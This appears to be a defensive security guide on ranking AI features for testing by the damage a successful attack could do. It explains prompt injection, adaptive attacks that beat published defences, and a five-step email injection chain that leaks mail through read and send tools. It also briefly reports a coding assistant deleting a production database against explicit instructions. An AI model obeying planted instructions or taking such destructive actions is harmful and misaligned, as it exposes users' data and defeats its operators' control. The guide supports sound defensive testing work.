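# How to rank AI features for security testing by the damage a successful attack could do

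## Prompt injection, data extraction and the case for ranking by damage

An organisation that uses large language models (LLMs, the AI models that read and write text) usually runs several AI features at once, such as a chatbot on the website, an assistant in staff mailboxes and a search tool for old contracts. An AI feature is one deployed use of a model together with its data, permissions, tools and users. Security testers attack these features to find weaknesses before outsiders do, but they seldom have time to attack all of them thoroughly, so someone has to choose an order. Ranking by blast radius means ordering the features by the damage a successful attack would do, and only then considering how likely the attack is to succeed.

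That departs from ordinary risk assessment, which weighs likelihood and damage together. The reason lies in the way language models take in text.

### The parts of an AI feature

A developer first writes standing instructions for the model, called the system prompt, such as to answer questions about deliveries and refuse everything else. A user then types a request. In most business features, the software also fetches material that neither of them wrote, such as an email, a web page or passages from a document store, and passes everything to the model as one long input. The model's output may be text shown on a screen, or it may be a request to use a tool, which is a function that acts outside the conversation by sending mail, querying a database or running code. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. An AI feature that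 chooses and calls tools over several steps to finish a task is called an agent.

A model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the root cause of the security problem is that nobody has a reliable way to mark some of those tokens as commands and the rest as data. Developers put labels around retrieved text, and training teaches models to give the developer's instructions more weight. But the labels are only more text, and a clever enough message may overcome the training.

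Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely fixed this with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that no equivalent exists for a model's input, so countermeasures can reduce the probability of an attack but not eliminate it.

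### What the attacks are, and what blast radius measures

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the feature. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in content the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a document. Indirect injection may work without any input from the user (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). It also lets more people attack the feature. Attacking a staff assistant directly requires a staff login, but an outsider may be able to attack it indirectly with only the email address of someone whose mail it reads.

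Data extraction means getting a feature to reveal data that the person asking isn't entitled to see. Prompt injection is one way to do it. Sometimes a plain question is enough, because the feature can read records that its user cannot and nothing checks the user's permissions before it answers.

Blast radius is everything an attacker could read, change or cause through a feature after a successful attack. It depends on the feature's data, tools and credentials, not on the attacker's skill or how well the model resisted.

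Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF containing a hidden instruction to find recent messages about bank details and send them to an outside address. The company has two AI features that run on the same model. One summarises attachments. It sees only the PDF and shows its summary to one clerk, so a successful injection produces a strange or, at worst, misleading summary. The other is a mailbox assistant that can search and send mail. If the same injection succeeds there, the bank details leave the company.

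A test at OpenAI is a small real example of a bounded blast radius. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI aimed GPT-Red, a model it trains to find injections, at an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. The damage was a few dollars and a colleague's lost order, because the attack could reach only prices and orders.

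### Why damage goes first

The argument for ranking features by potential damage is that nobody can rule out prompt injection, its success rate varies with the attacker's effort, and it is easier to establish what a feature's permissions allow than how well its model resists attack.

The arithmetic behind it is short. Write *p* for the chance that an attack on a feature succeeds over some period and *d* for the damage if it does. The expected loss is *p* × *d*. Feature A then belongs above feature B whenever

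*d*(A) / *d*(B) > *p*(B) / *p*(A).

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If a takeover of the mailbox assistant would do a thousand times as much damage as a takeover of the summariser, the summariser belongs first only if attackers are more than a thousand times as likely to succeed against it. A tester can be fairly sure that they are not, without knowing either probability. When the damages are similar, this reasoning doesn't help, and the tester needs another way to rank the features.

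If a defence brought *p* to zero for a feature, that feature's blast radius would stop mattering. The strongest evidence against counting on such a defence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success, against adaptive attacks, which repeatedly revise a text according to how the defended system responds. The attacks used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the mutations, and a competition of over 500 people. Against most of the defences, the success rate was above 90%.

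The adaptive search succeeded far more often than the original figures suggested. Two of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks the input to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against them, while the adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that screen text for injections, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON, another defence, runs the model a second time with a dummy task and compares the tool calls. Attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

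These percentages are not forecasts for deployed features. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget and, in the detector tests, fed back the detector's confidence score. Somebody who plants a sentence on a web page and never learns the result has a much harder job. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that would be, and they warn that the figures do not compare one defence with another. Some of the 12 defences were meant for a different problem, jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. For deployed features too, a successful attack shows that a defence is broken, but a failed one can only, in the paper's words, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

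### How often injection works now

Since then developers have trained their models heavily to resist injection, and published attack success rates have dropped. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time against an Anthropic model from November 2025, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5 gives a single-attempt success rate of 0.2% on a Gray Swan benchmark, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The newer test used 1,130 distinct attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, according to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

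Single-attempt success rates understate the risk from an attacker who can retry, though. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 that cover up to 200 attempts. The table compares the measured rates with a simple calculation. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent | Source |
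|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% | Schneier on Security |

Repeated attempts raise the success rate in every row, roughly tenfold over 15 attempts for the two most recent models. The measured rates are lower than they would be if attempts were independent, and far lower at 100 or 200 attempts. This is probably because successes cluster, so that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries. An average over scenarios is therefore hard to use for ranking features, because it doesn't show which kind of scenario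 a particular feature resembles.

The choice of model also matters. Within 15 attempts on the same benchmark as Opus 5, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. Anthropic published these comparisons, and its own model did best. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show over 97% accuracy on several indirect injection benchmarks. The two companies' results need not conflict, because a 3% failure rate per attempt would compound to about 37% over 15 independent attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes to OpenAI figures for a later model, GPT-6 Sol, of 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect. Cross writes for a small trade site, so these figures deserve some caution. If they are right, instructions planted in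 content succeed nearly 300 times as often as those typed directly.

Attack success also depends on the setting in which the model works. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without extra safeguards, but in a graphical interface it failed 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported attack success rates of 7.03% on single attempts in coding without safeguards, 2.09% with them, and about 31% in a web browser without safeguards. For Opus 5, the browser rate was 3.7% without safeguards and zero across 129 test scenarios with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

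Finding no successful attacks is good news, but it is a weak basis for a ranking. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything the browser agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each, and a later targeted attack by an independent researcher that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

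Attackers also improve. In the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, people still beat the automated search. The human participants together succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the search succeeded in 69%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, and human testers had succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but others can train a similar attacker, which would replace hours of expert work with computing time.

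Cisco found a comparable effect of persistence with direct prompts. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports results for 15 models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of attacks spread over a conversation. Three of Amazon's models showed the opposite effect, so testers can't assume that persistence helps the attacker. Counts of successful attacks can also mislead: Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which a higher count could come from repeating the same attack, and training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

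So *p* for a given feature depends on the model, the setting, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the attacker's skill, and several of these change every few months. A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can make many attempts. If the 0.2% rate held for each message, an attacker who sent a thousand messages would expect two successes.

### Permissions are easier to establish

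A tester can find out whether the mailbox assistant can send mail to outside addresses by checking its credentials and then trying it. The answer is yes or no, and it stays the same when the developer swaps in a new model. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions determine what a fooled model may do, and that they can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. If the credential reaches only one customer's record, a successful injection can expose at most that record through it.

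Estimating the blast radius is easier than measuring robustness, but it still isn't easy. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, Mend.io (2026) says that very few enterprises have a defensible inventory of which AI components can act and what they can reach. Mend.io sells tools for making such inventories, but the claim is plausible. The configured limits can also fail. Help Net Security's article on agentic failures describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that could let an attacker use pre-approved commands to deliver an attack. It also describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that could let the agent's own output redefine the boundary of the sandbox meant to confine it. A blast radius read from the configuration is therefore an estimate, and it is sometimes too low.

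Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects more broadly. He told ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can inspect and approve it in advance, and that security teams would do better to detect failures fast than to add controls. He seems right that behaviour can't be approved in advance. But a team can assess an agent's blast radius without predicting its behaviour, because the blast radius is everything the agent could reach, even by behaving in ways nobody foresaw. A team that prefers fast detection also still has to decide which agent to watch most closely.

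### The objection from incident records

All of this may matter little if hardly anybody attacks AI features in this way. The best-known evidence that such attacks are rare comes from the Top 10 for LLM Applications, even though it ranks prompt injection first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, released a new edition in August (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For this one, OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to identify the 6,639 that were detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this weighting because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy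 year of data should be able to shift an entry without overturning the judgement of hundreds of people.

Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's LLM Top 10 for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten by incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the OWASP document calls this the "defense effect".

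Defensive work may explain the low number of prompt injection incidents, but the count cannot support that explanation, because on this reasoning a high count and a low count would both indicate that injection is dangerous. Distinguishing effective defence from a shortage of attacks would require records of failed attempts, and vulnerability databases hold few of those. A simpler explanation is that attackers have not yet made serious use of prompt injection because stolen passwords and unpatched servers still work well for them.

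A third possibility is that some injection attacks were counted under other categories. If an agent reads a poisoned document and leaks a customer list, the incident could be classified as injection, as disclosure of sensitive information or as excessive agency, OWASP's term for a model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have. Sorting by outcome would therefore lower the count for injection. OWASP's separate report on agents lends this explanation some support. According to Help Net Security's account of the report, injection is the technique that links most of the agent incidents, and OWASP maps it to six of the ten categories on its list for agents.

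In a 2026 study, Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for text aimed at AI systems. They matched known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to check whether each passage looked out of place, and reviewed the rest by hand. Many of the early matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, notes to guide AI summaries, and efforts to keep AI systems off a site. A few were low-skill attempts to steal data, and some tried to make an assistant delete its user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

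That favours the rival reading, at least for the open web in early 2026. But the scan has large gaps. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and contains no private email, support tickets or uploaded CVs. An attacker who wants a particular company's data would write to that company and would not need a public page. The study measures attacks aimed at any AI system that happens to read the page, and it provides little evidence about targeted attacks.

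If the rival reading is correct and attacks are rare, that mainly affects how much an organisation should spend on testing for injection compared with patching servers or training staff. It matters much less for which AI feature to test first, because a low base rate reduces the expected loss of every feature and changes their order only if it reduces some proportionally more than others. If anything, such differences favour ranking by damage. Google expects attackers to weigh cost against benefit, and more capable AI systems to become more valuable targets. On that view, attackers put the most effort into the features where an attack could do the most damage, so *p* partly depends on *d*.

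The incident record also offers some support for ranking by damage. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and Invicti reports that the vote and the data agreed most clearly on this risk. Misinformation, where a model is wrong and something downstream acts on its output, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incidents. Both can cause harm without an attacker. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and Help Net Security observes that an injection would exploit the same permissions that made this failure possible. Ranking by what a feature can do puts such a feature near the top whether or not an attacker causes the failure.

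### Exposure as the second criterion

Likelihood still matters in the ranking, because features often have similar potential damage and some differences in likelihood are obvious. Suppose two contract search tools have the same documents, credentials and model, but only the company's own lawyers can add files to the first, while the opposing party uploads drafts to the second. A successful attack on either could do the same damage, but an attack on the second is more likely, so it makes sense to test that one first.

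They differ in exposure, meaning who can put text in front of the model and how easily. Unlike a success rate, exposure can be looked up by a tester, who can ask who may write to the mailbox, edit the wiki page or upload the file. Recording it takes some care, since text gets copied and an outsider's email may end up in an internal document, but exposure does not change each time a laboratory publishes a new system card.

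A reasonable rule is to rank features by damage first, then by exposure where the damage is similar. Scoring systems combine the two in different ways, and a feature that no outsider can reach, even indirectly, may deserve to rank lower than this rule would place it. Measured success rates have a smaller role. They can help a team choose between two models for the same feature, notice that an update has made attacks more likely to succeed, and judge how long to keep testing. A tester who stops after one failed attempt on Opus 5 has covered only the single-attempt case, where the success rate was 0.2%, but an attacker can keep going to a fifteenth attempt.

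## Recording what each feature can read, do and be told

Before trying any attack, a tester can collect nearly all the facts needed to rank features by damage and then by exposure. One page per feature is enough to record them.

| Field | What to write down | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | Every mailbox, folder and table within reach, including those the task never uses | Read the credential's scopes, then request a harmless test file from a place the feature should not reach |
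| Tools it can call | Each function, what it changes, and whether users can add more | Read the tool definitions in the running version |
| Identity and credentials | The account it acts as, its scopes and expiry date, and which other features share it | Look up the grant in the connected system's admin console |
| Who can place text in its input | Every source the model reads and who can write to each | Check the write permissions on each source |
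| Where its output goes | Screens, recipients, other systems, logs | Follow one test output to every place it appears |
| What happens without human approval | Actions that take effect before anyone sees them | Trigger a harmless action from a test account and see whether it waits |
| How long memory lasts | Stored conversations and notes, and who shares them | Give it a harmless fact, then ask for that fact in a later session and from a second account |
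| Who owns it | A named person who can change it or switch it off | Ask that person to confirm |

Testers can easily record the output field too narrowly. Any output that leaves the organisation is a possible exfiltration channel, a route by which data the model has read can reach an attacker. A web link in an answer can serve as well as an email. Devansh's *AI pentest scoping playbook* suggests also asking whether users can add their own plugins, whether an agent can start other agents, and who can read the logs. If users can add plugins, the list of tools is accurate only as of the day the tester wrote it.

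The feature's owner is the right person to ask first, because the owner knows what the feature is for. But owners describe the feature's task, which may not reveal every permission an attacker would gain. For example, the owner of a mailbox assistant may say that it drafts replies, without knowing that whoever installed it also gave it permission to send them.

Logs show what a feature has done so far, which is the minimum it can do. Scopes list what its credential should allow, which is closer to a maximum, though other settings may narrow it. Asking the model what it can access does not count as a check. A trial call with a test account can settle a particular doubt if the tester reads the result correctly. When the model refuses to open a file, the credential may still allow it, and prompt injection can get past such refusals. Where possible, the tester should therefore make the call directly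 with the feature's own credential, without going through the model.

### Effective permissions

A feature's effective permissions are what its credentials allow in practice, not what its task needs or its documentation states. Many of these credentials use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application access to another without sharing a password. The person approves a list of scopes, such as "read mail", and the application receives a token, a string of characters it sends with each request. Anyone who holds the token can usually use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

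Effective permissions tend to outgrow the task. An assistant that an employee connects to her own account may inherit everything she can open, including folders from a project she left three years ago. A service account, which is a login for software, may serve several features at once. Each time one of them needs something new, an administrator widens the account, and all the others gain the same access. (Shared credentials cause further trouble in features that serve customers.)

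An agent can also keep its access after the employee who set it up leaves. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* gives an example, without naming a company, of an agent that reconciles invoices and flags unusual payments. Its OAuth grant stays active when the employee leaves, and it keeps reading suppliers' bank details and internal approval notes after its purpose has changed. Nothing looks wrong, because the token is valid and each system accepts it.

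Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack calls the broader problem "authorization sprawl". According to Krebs on Security (2025), he applies the term to attackers who move between systems with legitimate access tokens, and who often escape notice because they use only access already granted. Governments have noticed the problem in agents too. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents from six agencies in five countries. According to TechInformed, the guidance's five areas of risk include privilege and accountability.

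### How far one chatbot's tokens reached

The Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025 shows how much access an AI chat product can accumulate. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. To pass those leads on, it held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

According to Salesloft, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into the company's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens from there. The intruder didn't need to fool the chatbot with prompt injection, so the breach isn't evidence of how often prompt injection works.

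From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google's investigators first published Salesloft's indication that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, they reported that the thief had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security, the services concerned included Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. A customer who had recorded Drift as "chatbot, connects to Salesforce" might therefore have missed some of the systems it could reach.

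Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually full account of its own loss. It used Drift to let any website visitor contact it. On 12 August, the intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the stolen credential and listed every type of record there. Five days later, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found that the loss was limited to this text and the accompanying contact details. But its timeline also lists a query for users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, so the credential probably gave access to more data than the intruder exported, and a feature's record should describe all of that access.

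Some customers had also pasted passwords or keys into their support cases, although Cloudflare did not ask for them. A search of the stolen text found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let software act on a customer's account. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. "Support tickets" is therefore too short an entry for the data field. Wherever people type freely, the tester should search a sample for credentials, because an attacker who finds some can use them to reach systems that the feature has no access to.

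Someone who steals a chatbot's Salesforce token can call Salesforce directly, while someone who injects instructions into the chatbot can only use the functions its developers gave it. If its only tool creates new leads, an injection can only create false leads, even if the token allows much more. If the tool runs any query the model writes, an injection can do nearly as much as a stolen token. The record needs fields for both the credential and the tool definitions because the tools may allow less than the credential does.

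Some protections work only against stolen tokens. The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempt failed because the connection came from an internet address that Okta had not authorised. That restriction would probably not stop an injection, because the feature itself would make the request from an approved address. Testers ranking features for injection tests shouldn't lower their estimate of a feature's damage because of it.

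SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes an orphaned credential, one that outlives the feature or person it served. SpyCloud says it was "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, yet it had to cut off a Drift token to its Salesforce system after learning of the breach. Trend Micro infers that nobody had properly deactivated the token when the contract ended. A list of the AI features in use would have left it out, so the tester also needs to start from the credentials and match every live grant to a feature and an owner. Grants that match nothing are candidates for revocation, which takes less work than testing them. Starting in late October 2025, attackers carried out the same kind of theft by replaying tokens from another business application, Gainsight (Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*).

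### The exposure scale

A feature's exposure depends on who can write the text it reads, from a few trusted colleagues to anyone. Four levels of exposure are enough for a first ranking.

| Level | Who can put text in front of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small group of trusted staff | A contract search tool to which only the company's lawyers add files |
| 2 | Any employee or contractor | An assistant that answers from the staff wiki |
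| 3 | Outsiders with an account or an upload link, such as customers and suppliers | A tool that reads drafts from the other side in a negotiation |
| 4 | Anyone who can send an email, open a public chat or publish a page | A mailbox assistant, a website chatbot, an agent that browses the web |

Of the sources a feature reads, the one most open to outsiders determines the feature's level, regardless of who uses it. Help Net Security suggests asking whether an agent is internal only or whether outside users, partners or public links can interact with it. Asking this would identify a public chatbot but could miss a mailbox assistant that only staff use, even though it reads email from outsiders.

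The tester should also check where each source gets its content. A ticket system may be open only to staff, but if it turns incoming emails into tickets, a feature that summarises tickets belongs at level 4. Tool results and the tool descriptions given to the model also count as sources, so an outside company that supplies a tool can add text to what the model reads.

The levels only rank features by exposure, so a level 4 feature isn't twice as exposed as a level 2 feature. Features within a level can also differ a good deal. For example, an attacker can target one company more easily by email than through a web page. A short note beside the number is enough to record that difference.

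### Features nobody listed

An inventory that starts from purchase records will miss the tools that employees connect for themselves. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported a breach at Vercel, a web hosting company. At least one employee had used a Vercel work account to sign up for Context.ai's AI office suite and had granted it "Allow All" permissions. An intruder at Context.ai apparently obtained the resulting token and used it to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Field Effect adds that the employee had signed up independently and that Vercel was not an enterprise customer of Context.ai. This too was token theft, but an attacker who injected instructions into the office suite would have had the same broad permissions to exploit.

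Administrators of Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and similar systems can list the outside applications with access to staff accounts, and the scopes each one holds. That list is the best place to start. Network logs may also show traffic to AI providers, and expense claims may show small subscriptions.

AI features are harder to notice in software that the organisation approved long ago. Suppose a company has used the same document store for eight years, and the supplier switches on an assistant that answers questions from the files. The assistant can read eight years of documents from its first day, without a new purchase, login or security review. Help Net Security argues that approved AI tools need as much oversight as unapproved ones, because approval shows only that staff may use the tool, not that anyone has properly limited each agent, integration and data path. For each major application,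 somebody should check the release notes and admin settings for AI functions, then open a separate record for every function that is on, because one product may contain several features with different permissions.

### AgentRiskBOM, a machine-readable record

A software bill of materials is a list of the components inside a program. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a similar file for agents that lists what the agent may do. The file's ten groups of fields cover the agent's identity and owner, model, prompts, tools, memory and data, orchestration (including whether it can run code or browse), autonomy and approvals, links to other agents, audit logs, and the origin of the record. Most of the eight fields above have a counterpart in this file, but it is more detailed and has a fixed format, so a program can compare two versions of it.

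Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, and it fitted all of them. They then checked whether the record held the fields a reviewer would need to notice each kind of risk, using 52 scenarios in 14 categories. It did for all the categories that applied, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software list and 20.9% for an existing format that describes AI models. They had chosen the fields and assembled the scenarios themselves, so a perfect score is not surprising. They also made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their comparison program identified every one. The program would still miss a change that nobody had declared. They ran no live attacks, so the study doesn't test whether the record predicts damage.

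Its results on scoring are more useful for ranking. The main formula combined six inputs, including autonomy, the most powerful tool and the sensitivity of the data, into a score out of 100. A second formula with different weights put the agents in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73) but gave them the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46% of the time. The order seems to depend less on the choice of formula than the labels do. Seven of the 13 agents had both high autonomy and powerful tools, yet the main formula labelled only one of them High and none Critical. Somebody who read only the labels would have overlooked the other six, so the fields are worth keeping next to any score.

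The agents also scored poorly on a measure of whether investigators could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and retrieval agents, which answer from stored documents, averaged 21.0. Testers will probably find that the logs they want for checking a record do not exist.

The proposal's most practical idea is comparing versions. A record goes out of date when somebody adds a tool that can write, widens a credential's access or turns on memory, even if the model and the code stay the same. An organisation that keeps its records next to its configuration files can require a new review of the ranking whenever one of these fields changes.

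### When a field is blank

Dutta and Moharir allow "unknown" as a value, but they warn that incomplete records can hide risk. Devansh is stricter and says that anyone who can't answer all of his scoping questions isn't ready to plan a test. But teams can't wait for every answer before ranking features, and they can't treat "unknown" as harmless either, because that would put the features people understand least at the bottom.

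When a value is unknown, it is safer to assume the worse one until somebody checks. If nobody knows whether a credential can write or only read, the record should list write access. If nobody can say who may add files to a folder, the feature goes to level 4. If the assumption is wrong, the result is usually a little checking or some unnecessary testing, which is better than risking a dangerous feature going untested. The rule also gives owners a reason to find the answer, since that is the only way to move their feature to a lower level.

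If half the fields are blank and the tester fills each with the worst value imaginable, every feature lands at the top and the ranking is useless. Assumed values should therefore be consistent with what the tester already knows. For example, a feature known to connect only to the holiday calendar shouldn't be recorded as able to send payments just because its tool list is missing. The tester should also mark each assumed value so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding. The tester can then start with the blanks that could change the order. If a feature ranks second only because nobody has looked up its credential, it is worth spending ten minutes in the admin console to check. A feature that already ranks first on confirmed facts can keep its blanks until the test.

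## Agents with tool access

An agent can act only through its tools and credentials, so those two fields of the record account for most of its blast radius. But a list of tool names doesn't show how much damage each tool could do. A tool called "calendar" might only look up free slots, or it might be able to cancel every meeting in the company. The tester has to work out what each tool can change, how bad its worst use would be, and what an attacker could do by combining it with the others.

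### Grading the tools one at a time

A simple way to start is to sort the tools by effect.

| Effect | Example | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search a mailbox, query a customer table | Confidential data, if there is also a way to get it out |
| Write | Edit a record, delete a file, change a firewall rule | Lost or false data, or a weakened system |
| Send outside | Send an email, post to a public page | A way out for data, and messages in the company's name |
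| Spend | Issue a refund, order stock, start cloud servers | Money or goods |
| Run code | Execute a script or a shell command | Anything the machine and its credentials can do |
| Change permissions | Share a folder, create an account, issue a key | Access that lasts after the attack has ended |

A tool can belong in several rows. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can also send data, because the address it requests can carry that data to whoever runs the site.

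Tools that run code need the most care. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the previous edition of its Top 10, gives the example of an application that only needs to save its output to a file. If the developer uses a tool that runs shell commands, when one that only writes files would be enough, an attacker can make it run any other command too. Unless something confines it, a shell tool should therefore be graded by the worst thing anyone could do from that machine, whatever the developer meant it for.

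The tester can then grade each tool on four properties.

| Property | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Someone can undo it in minutes | Undoing it takes days or costs money | Nobody can undo it, as with disclosed data |
| Reach | One record or one user | One team or one customer | The whole organisation, or its customers |
| Privilege | No more than the user already has | More than the user has | Administrator rights, or the power to grant access |
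| Speed relative to detection | Someone would notice before a second action | Many actions would happen first | The damage would be complete before anyone looked |

It is better to use the four grades to describe each feature's worst realistic case in a sentence, and compare those sentences, than to average the grades. An average would rate a tool that deletes backups as safer if it ran slowly, even though it would be just as dangerous.

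Speed multiplies the damage an agent can do. For repeated actions, the loss is roughly the harm per action, times the number of actions per hour, times the hours until someone stops them. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $50, the payment system accepts 200 an hour, and staff check refunds every six hours. An attacker could take $60,000 before the next check. A cap of ten refunds an hour would reduce that to $3,000. OWASP recommends such limits to give monitoring more time to work, but notes that they don't prevent the problem.

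A cap on the number of calls limits the damage much less when a tool can export a whole table in one call. The intruder who used Cloudflare's stolen chatbot credential copied the text of the company's support cases in about three minutes. The tester should therefore record how much data a single call to each reading tool can return.

### How a read and a send become a leak

Grading the tools separately can still miss the worst case. A mailbox assistant may have a search tool, which shows a user her own mail, and a send tool, which she could use herself anyway. Neither looks alarming. OWASP uses the same kind of assistant to show how an incoming email could turn the two into a leak. In terms of data flow, the attack has five steps:

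1. An outsider sends the user an email that contains instructions for the assistant. At this point the text is only stored in the mailbox.
2. The user asks for a summary of her new mail. The software calls the read tool and adds the email to the model's input, next to her request.
3. The model follows the outsider's instructions and requests a search for sensitive messages. The software runs the search with the user's credential, and the mail server returns the results because she is entitled to see them.
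4. The results are now in the same input as the outsider's instructions. The model copies them into the text of a new message and requests the send tool.
5. The mail server accepts the message, because it comes from a valid account, and delivers it to the outsider.

At each step, the server correctly confirmed that the account was allowed to make the call, but nobody checked whether text from a stranger should determine where the user's private mail goes.

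To find such chains, the tester can make one list of everything that brings data into the model's input and another of everything that carries data out. An agent with five sources and three ways out has 15 pairs, but examining all of them is seldom necessary. If nothing keeps the tools apart, the most sensitive source and the least controlled way out already give the worst leak. (Two published rules of thumb, the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two, turn similar reasoning into a quick check.)

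Other combinations of capabilities are also dangerous. An agent that can share folders can disclose a file without a send tool by giving an outsider access. An agent that can write a file may be able to run code if another program later executes that file. If two agents pass text to each other, an attacker who controls one may be able to direct the other, so their tools belong on one list.

The same call can also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In *STARS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability risk, which comes from what a tool can do in general, from activation risk, which comes from a particular call. For example, using a shell to list local files is usually fine, but using it to collect secrets because of instructions on a web page is not. They built 3,000 records of proposed tool calls and tested methods for ranking the dangerous ones first.

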